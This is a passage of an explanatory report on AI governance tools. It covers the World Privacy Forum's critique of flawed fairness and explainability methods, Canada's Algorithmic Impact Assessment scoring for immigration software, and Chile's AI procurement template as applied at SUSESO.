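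Some of the OECD's 15 entries are also doubtful. Twelve involve Shapley values or LIME, and the other three are fairness packages. But two of the twelve, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate how much each training example contributes to a model, so the criticisms of SHAP as an explanation of decisions do not apply to them directly.

Kaye and Dixon counted Chile's bidding terms among the seven tools the report faults because the terms list LIME as one possible method. They also gave the terms some of the report's warmest praise for telling agencies to choose fairness metrics that suit the problem. The two judgments are compatible, but the percentage alone does not show that one of the seven was a model for the others.

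The figure could also be too low. Kaye and Dixon looked for only three measures, so they would not have counted a tool that relied on a different poor measure. Singapore's 2023 catalogue of tests for language models was among the 18 tools they reviewed but not the seven they counted, although its publishers declined to vouch for the reliability of the tests they recommended.

Some press accounts made the finding sound firmer. VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools included "faulty fixes" and that the GAO had "touted" IBM's package. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, wrote that more than a third had "critical flaws". Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard-setting* kept the report's wording, "mention, recommend, or incorporate". Kaye (2024) herself referred to "faulty AI fixes" in *Risky Analysis*, a summary she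 wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the same title as the report, so reporters did not invent the stronger language. She should have kept the report's wording, because a document that mentions a questionable method is not necessarily faulty.

### Remedies

Kaye and Dixon wanted publishers to document these tools as manufacturers document products, but did not ask governments to abandon the tools. The documentation would state who made each tool and when, what it is for, where people should not use it, what it costs to run, and how it performed in tests. They also wanted publishers to disclose who paid for or donated a tool. That disclosure matters in cases like IBM's, which developed AI Fairness 360, gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, and is now a leading member of the foundation that sets AI Verify's direction.

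For testing, Risky Analysis proposed the plan-do-check-act cycle from ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. A publisher would first state a tool's purpose and decide what counts as acceptable performance, then run experiments, including deliberate attempts to fool the tool. It would then ask outside experts whether the tests were good enough, publish the results, revise the tool and start again. For LIME, this could mean building a model whose workings are known, running LIME on it 50 times, and checking how often it identified the right features.

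Risky Analysis also proposed that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a way to evaluate governance tools and recommend how to develop and use them. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework was among the 18 tools. The OECD would add information about each tool's validity, data policy and funding to its catalogue, to make it a model for others.

These proposals are sensible but mostly about procedure. A publisher can document a bad measure thoroughly, and ISO 9001 can show that a company follows its own process without showing that the process produces good results. Adversarial testing is the most valuable proposal because it can show that a tool does not work, as Slack's experiment did. Kaye and Dixon acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well existing standards would suit AI governance tools.

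Kaye explained some of the thinking behind the proposals in a January 2024 interview, published at Tech Policy Press as *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024). She wanted technology companies to take part because they know how their systems work, but she did not want them "grading their own homework". She said governments sometimes accepted the industry's answers without questioning them. She preferred Chile's approach, in which an agency tells vendors what to measure.

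In the same interview, Kaye criticised the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for focusing on personal data. She argued that AI systems can combine apparently harmless datasets to reveal sensitive facts, so the absence of identifying information does not make a system safe. That is true, but the GDPR already covers part of the problem. Its definition of personal data includes any information that relates to an identifiable person, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts get the same special protection as the facts themselves. Her criticism is more persuasive about groups, because a model trained on anonymous records can still lead an insurer to treat everyone in a neighbourhood worse.

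### Changes since 2023

Dixon told VentureBeat that concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements within six months. The OECD seemed receptive. Karine Perset, who led its work on AI governance, told Andrews that she agreed with the concerns, that the OECD could not vet every tool, and that it was working on a way for people to report problems. The two organisations knew each other well, since Dixon had helped to create the OECD's catalogue, but the catalogue was still among the seven.

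By the summer of 2026 the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* had grown, but its quality control was still confusing. According to its explanatory notes, staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but the disclaimer below describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". The notes do not mention a channel for reporting faulty tools, though users can submit accounts of their experience. The OECD removes entries that go two years without an update. It also imports popular projects automatically from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and uses ChatGPT to help label them. Popularity is a poor filter, since SHAP and LIME are among the most popular methods of their kind. One recent addition, a program that looks for unusual water use in Amazon's buildings, has little to do with making AI trustworthy.

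In May 2024 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation turned to language models, releasing Project Moonshot, a toolkit that runs benchmarks and adversarial tests on them. This shift largely avoids the dispute over SHAP, which remains relevant because banks and employers still use older kinds of model to score people. In July 2024 NIST published a generative AI companion to its risk framework, but it gives guidance on managing AI systems and does not set up a programme for testing governance tools. The World Privacy Forum again asked for support for such testing in its comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, so it evidently thought more work was needed.

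The four-fifths rule has meanwhile lost support in the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. The EEOC then planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected in its 2026 agenda that it would take final action in November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027, and it said the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree pointed out that an agenda is a statement of intent and does not change the law.

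Rescission would also leave the ban on disparate impact in hiring intact, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC (2026) notes that it can make binding regulations under that part of the act only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Employers would still need some way to check for unequal outcomes, and many would probably keep using the 80% figure out of habit. Software with the threshold built in will keep applying it until somebody updates the code.

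## How Canada and Chile used their AI governance tools

Kaye and Dixon had judged governance tools mostly by reading their documentation. In 2024 Kaye began publishing interviews with people who worked with the tools, in a World Privacy Forum series that covered Canada in August and Chile in November. Each study relies on a few interviews. For the Canadian study, *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), Kaye interviewed two officials who oversee the government's assessment process and a lawyer who reads the results. For the Chilean study, she interviewed two staff members at one agency and a researcher who had advised it.

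### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire for software that makes or supports government decisions about people. Federal agencies have had to complete it since April 2019. They fill it in when they start designing a system and again before launch, and then publish the final version.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment has 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum determines the system's impact level. Precautions lower the risk score by 15%, but only if an agency earns at least 80% of the points for them. For example, a system with 90 risk points is at 53%, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II.

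Higher levels have stricter requirements. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) specifies the number of outside reviewers, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the rule on human decisions at the top two levels.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert reviewers | Who may make the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system alone |
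| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | The system alone |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | A human makes the final decision |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | A human makes the final decision |

From Level II upwards, agencies must also tell people in plain language that they are using the system, and analyse its effects on different groups. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a model that helps officials prioritise old benefit claims for recalculation scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which requires neither step.

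The Secretariat decides how many points each answer is worth, and some of its choices are odd. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, but zero in every other area, would have 60 points, or 36%. That would put it at Level II, where an agency could let it make decisions on its own. No real system would score this way, but the example shows how much the total can understate a serious harm.

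Agencies also score their own systems. Under the official instructions, an agency that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer because the agency knows less about it. Peer reviewers are supposed to start by checking the answers and confirming the level. But Level I systems have no peer reviewers, so an agency that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

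Kaye warned that scores like these can create their own risks if people make errors or misread them. She explained that using personal data adds points, but she did not examine how the weights add up.

### Immigration cases

In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon had used an immigration system to show what an AIA looks like in practice. Visitors who want to stay longer in Canada can apply for a visitor record, and Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort the applications. According to IRCC (2022), the software looks for routine applications, using rules developed with officers or derived by machine learning from past files. It can find those applicants eligible, and an officer then checks whether they are still admissible and makes the final decision. It sorts the other applications by complexity and assigns them to officers for a full assessment. It cannot refuse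 anyone or recommend a refusal.

In the AIA, IRCC answered "Yes" when asked whether the system would replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion. That answer added four points, and the system was rated Level II. The answer is consistent with the department's promise that officers always decide, because the software can settle eligibility while an officer decides the application. Four points are 2.4% of today's maximum, so a "Yes" changes a system's level only if its score is already close to a boundary.

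IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for a similar tool, which sorts work permit applications, lists the points for every answer. The department received four points because the tool makes assessments that require judgement, four because it connects to other IT systems, and four because the stakes of the decisions were very high. Yet the department rated the likely effects on applicants' rights, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", at one point each. It explained that the tool can only approve eligibility, and that it expected faster processing for everyone because officers would have more time for difficult cases. The low ratings were reasonable if that happened, but nobody could test the forecast before the tool was in use.

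The work permit tool scored 52 points and was also rated Level II. IRCC left the final decision to its officers, though the directive did not require this at that level.

By August 2024, Canadian agencies had published 22 AIAs, nearly half of them for immigration systems. Others covered air cargo screening, disability benefits for veterans, and police software that sorts images of child sexual abuse. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a parliamentary inquiry, lists seven of the department's own AIAs. The first four were at Level II, including one for applications from privately sponsored refugees. Kaye did not report how many systems should have had an AIA, so the total is weak evidence of how well agencies were complying.

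Kaye interviewed two officials who oversee the AIA, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall of the Treasury Board Secretariat. Deshaies said the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments had often handled the early ones, and he thought technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be ill-equipped for the job. Both recommended teams that also include lawyers and specialists in the service concerned, and Hall said such teams had improved IRCC's assessments.

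Their advice is plausible, since a programmer may know what data a system uses but not what happens to somebody it wrongly flags. However, Deshaies and Hall were judging a process they run, and Kaye quoted nobody from the agencies that fill in the form. Those agencies also do not have to consult the Secretariat's team.

In 2023 the Secretariat added a requirement to assess how systems affect different groups, using Gender-based Analysis Plus, which covers age, disability, race, language, religion and economic status as well as gender. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that such an analysis can be useful to outsiders. AIAs are the main public source of information about the software that handles his clients' cases. Tao and other lawyers had asked for the group analyses behind them, with little success.

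Then IRCC published one for a tool that helps process work permits for young people from abroad. The briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* described this as part of the department's effort to be more transparent. The lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. Tao called the publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure" and hoped IRCC would open up further.

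This is Kaye's best evidence that Canada's process can help the people it is meant to protect. But the revealing details came from an attachment that IRCC rarely released, not from the questionnaire that every agency has to publish. In the work permit AIA, the department wrote that the public may not see the tool's rules because disclosure could harm the integrity of the immigration system. The concern is real, since applicants could tailor their answers to known rules. But withholding the rules also means that a lawyer can read the whole AIA without learning why the software sorted a client into a particular group.

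### An independent study and a longer questionnaire

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem without relying on officials. The study compared what applicants wrote on Reddit with IRCC's AIA for a system that sorts visitor visa applications from overseas. Only nine of the AIA's 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer. IRCC reported that the system was not difficult to explain, and reviewers from Canada's National Research Council praised its decision-tree model as transparent.

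Applicants were still guessing how decisions were made. One Reddit user said a friend had been refused a transit visa for a stopover of about four hours after reporting C$1,500 for the stay, and asked whether that was too little. Others compared waiting times or wondered whether a US visa would help. Das and colleagues concluded that the AIA made the system understandable to officials and reviewers but not to applicants, and that it gave too little weight to the harm of waiting. They also argued that the software helps applicants with routine cases most, while people with complicated cases continue to wait.

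The study is more convincing about the questionnaire than about the software. Reddit users cannot tell whether the software slowed their applications, and officers make all the refusals. Also, only about 5% of the 3,227 posts the researchers collected were specifically about visitor visas.

The Secretariat had meanwhile lengthened the questionnaire from the 51 risk questions in its earlier guidance to 65. The form that IRCC completed for work permits in 2023 had two questions about the algorithm, on whether it was secret and whether it was hard to explain. The current form has nine. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), one is whether the agency has checked for proxies, which are variables that stand in for protected characteristics, as a postcode can for race. Agencies must also report whether they have tested the system's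 performance for different groups and for people with various disabilities, and explain why if they have not.

Another question asks how badly the system could affect people by wrongly overlooking them. This applies to sorting software, which can fail to recognise a routine application and send it to a slower queue. The revision addresses part of the criticism, but it did not satisfy Das and colleagues, who criticised the revised 65-question AIA for its closed questions. Agencies had until June 24, 2026 to bring existing systems into line with the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

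### Chile's bidding template

Chile included its AI requirements in the purchasing process, an area where Kaye had argued in 2019 that governments needed better rules. Kaye's second *AI Governance on the Ground* study (2024) is about SUSESO, the agency that hears final appeals over medical leave payments. About 80 people there handle around 200,000 claims a year, or roughly ten per person each working day. Some 20,000 claims were waiting when Kaye did her interviews. Rodrigo Moya, who manages technology projects there, told her that most claimants have lower incomes and may need the money for food and bills.

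In 2023 SUSESO hired vendors for two projects. The first was a model to help process medical leave claims. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. SUSESO expected to start using the model within months of Kaye's study. The second project was an audit of a model the agency already used for occupational mental health claims, such as those for depression after harassment at work. The auditors were to examine that model for bias and transparency, among other things.

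SUSESO chose both vendors using ChileCompra's bidding template, which had become mandatory for government AI purchases in December 2022. The template included the instructions on fairness metrics that Kaye and Dixon had praised. It also suggested standard ways to document data and models, and an impact assessment for the use of personal data. ChileCompra wanted companies seeking government contracts to build these considerations into their products.

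Moya called the template "rigid". He said it gave too much weight to price and competition, and he would have preferred more on a vendor's experience with data protection, bias and explainability. An agency that buys a cheap model from an inexperienced vendor may have to find the model's faults itself.

But experience was scarce. GobLab, a public innovation lab at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, helped develop the template. Its acting director, Romina Garrido, said in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* that many potential vendors, even large ones, were unfamiliar with AI ethics and the new requirements, so GobLab had to write guides for them. Weighting experience heavily would have left few eligible bidders and shut out the start-ups that the project wanted to support. A better compromise might have been to set a minimum standard of competence and then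 choose by price among the bidders who met it.

Moya still thought the template had achieved its main purpose. It forced suppliers to analyse the impact of their systems and document the results, and it helped him convince colleagues in other units, such as finance, that this mattered. He admitted he had needed the push himself, because deadlines and budgets left little time for ethics. His account is more persuasive than praise from the template's designers would have been, because he disliked much of the template. But it is evidence that people did more work, not that the models became fairer. The Forum later made his story into a podcast episode, *Why Rodrigo Moya Changed His Mind about Chile’s AI Governance Tool*, which also features Mariana German, a GobLab researcher.

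The mandate lasted about a year. In December 2023, ChileCompra revoked the template, along with others, to adapt them to a new procurement law. That month it also issued a nonbinding directive with similar advice, which it updated on March 12, 2026. According to the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026), the new version recommends audits of algorithms, data protection assessments and decisions that people can understand. It covers every type of public purchase but is still not binding. Agencies therefore have more of the flexibility Moya wanted, but they no longer face the requirement he found useful. His account suggests that busy project managers will often skip work that isn't required.

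### Fairness scores and human decisions

GobLab also helped SUSESO evaluate its models, supplying a transparency form and a tool for measuring bias. The evaluations used two common fairness metrics. Statistical parity difference is one group's approval rate minus another's, and the disparate impact ratio, which is used in the four-fifths rule, is one rate divided by the other. If a model approves 45% of women's claims and 60% of men's, the difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.75. If it approves 80% and 95%, the difference is the same but the ratio is 0.84.

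The rule would flag the first result and pass the second. Kaye did not say whether SUSESO or GobLab used the rule's 80% threshold, which is surprising because she had criticised the rule's export a year earlier. Neither metric can show whether the rejected claims deserved payment. GobLab was not a fully independent evaluator, as it had helped create the template and took part in weekly meetings about the claims model.

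SUSESO had not settled whether the claims model would advise its staff or decide cases by itself, and Moya said the template offered no guidance on this. He wanted people to make decisions that affect livelihoods. He also worried that a good result on a fairness test would become an argument for full automation. He had reason to worry, because a model that wrongly decided only 1% of 200,000 claims would make 2,000 mistakes a year, and both fairness metrics could still look perfect if those mistakes fell evenly on men and women.

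Kaye treated this as a wider gap in AI policy. She reported that unnamed people at other government agencies also used tools that failed to address how humans and algorithms should work together. Canada has a rule, but it depends on a total score that can be moderate even when the stakes are very high, as in the work permit AIA. Requiring a human decision is also a weak safeguard if the human has no time to disagree with the software. SUSESO's staff, who each handle about ten cases a day, would be under pressure to accept the model's suggestions.

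### The 2025 workshop paper

Kaye examined the two cases alongside a third, Singapore, in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (2025), a paper for the Fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness. She concluded that governance tools need adequate assessment before release, but that some flaws may become visible only when people use them. *Risky Analysis* had put more emphasis on testing tools in advance. In two further episodes of the Forum's podcast, Kaye and Dixon discuss the origins of the research (*How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile*) and Kaye talks about the paper (*What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*).

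Chile's experience supports her conclusion up to a point. GobLab and ChileCompra had tested their approach on two purchases before the template became mandatory: a model to help the National Health Fund prevent fraud, and a system to measure the quality of legal work that the Public Defender's Office outsourced. Moya still ran into problems. A careful reader could have found some of them without a live project, such as the template's lack of guidance on human decisions, but the template's effect on SUSESO's finance staff would have been much harder to predict from the text.

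Learning through use can also harm claimants if the tool misses a fault in the model. An agency can reduce that risk by running a new model alongside its staff and comparing their results before the model influences any payments.
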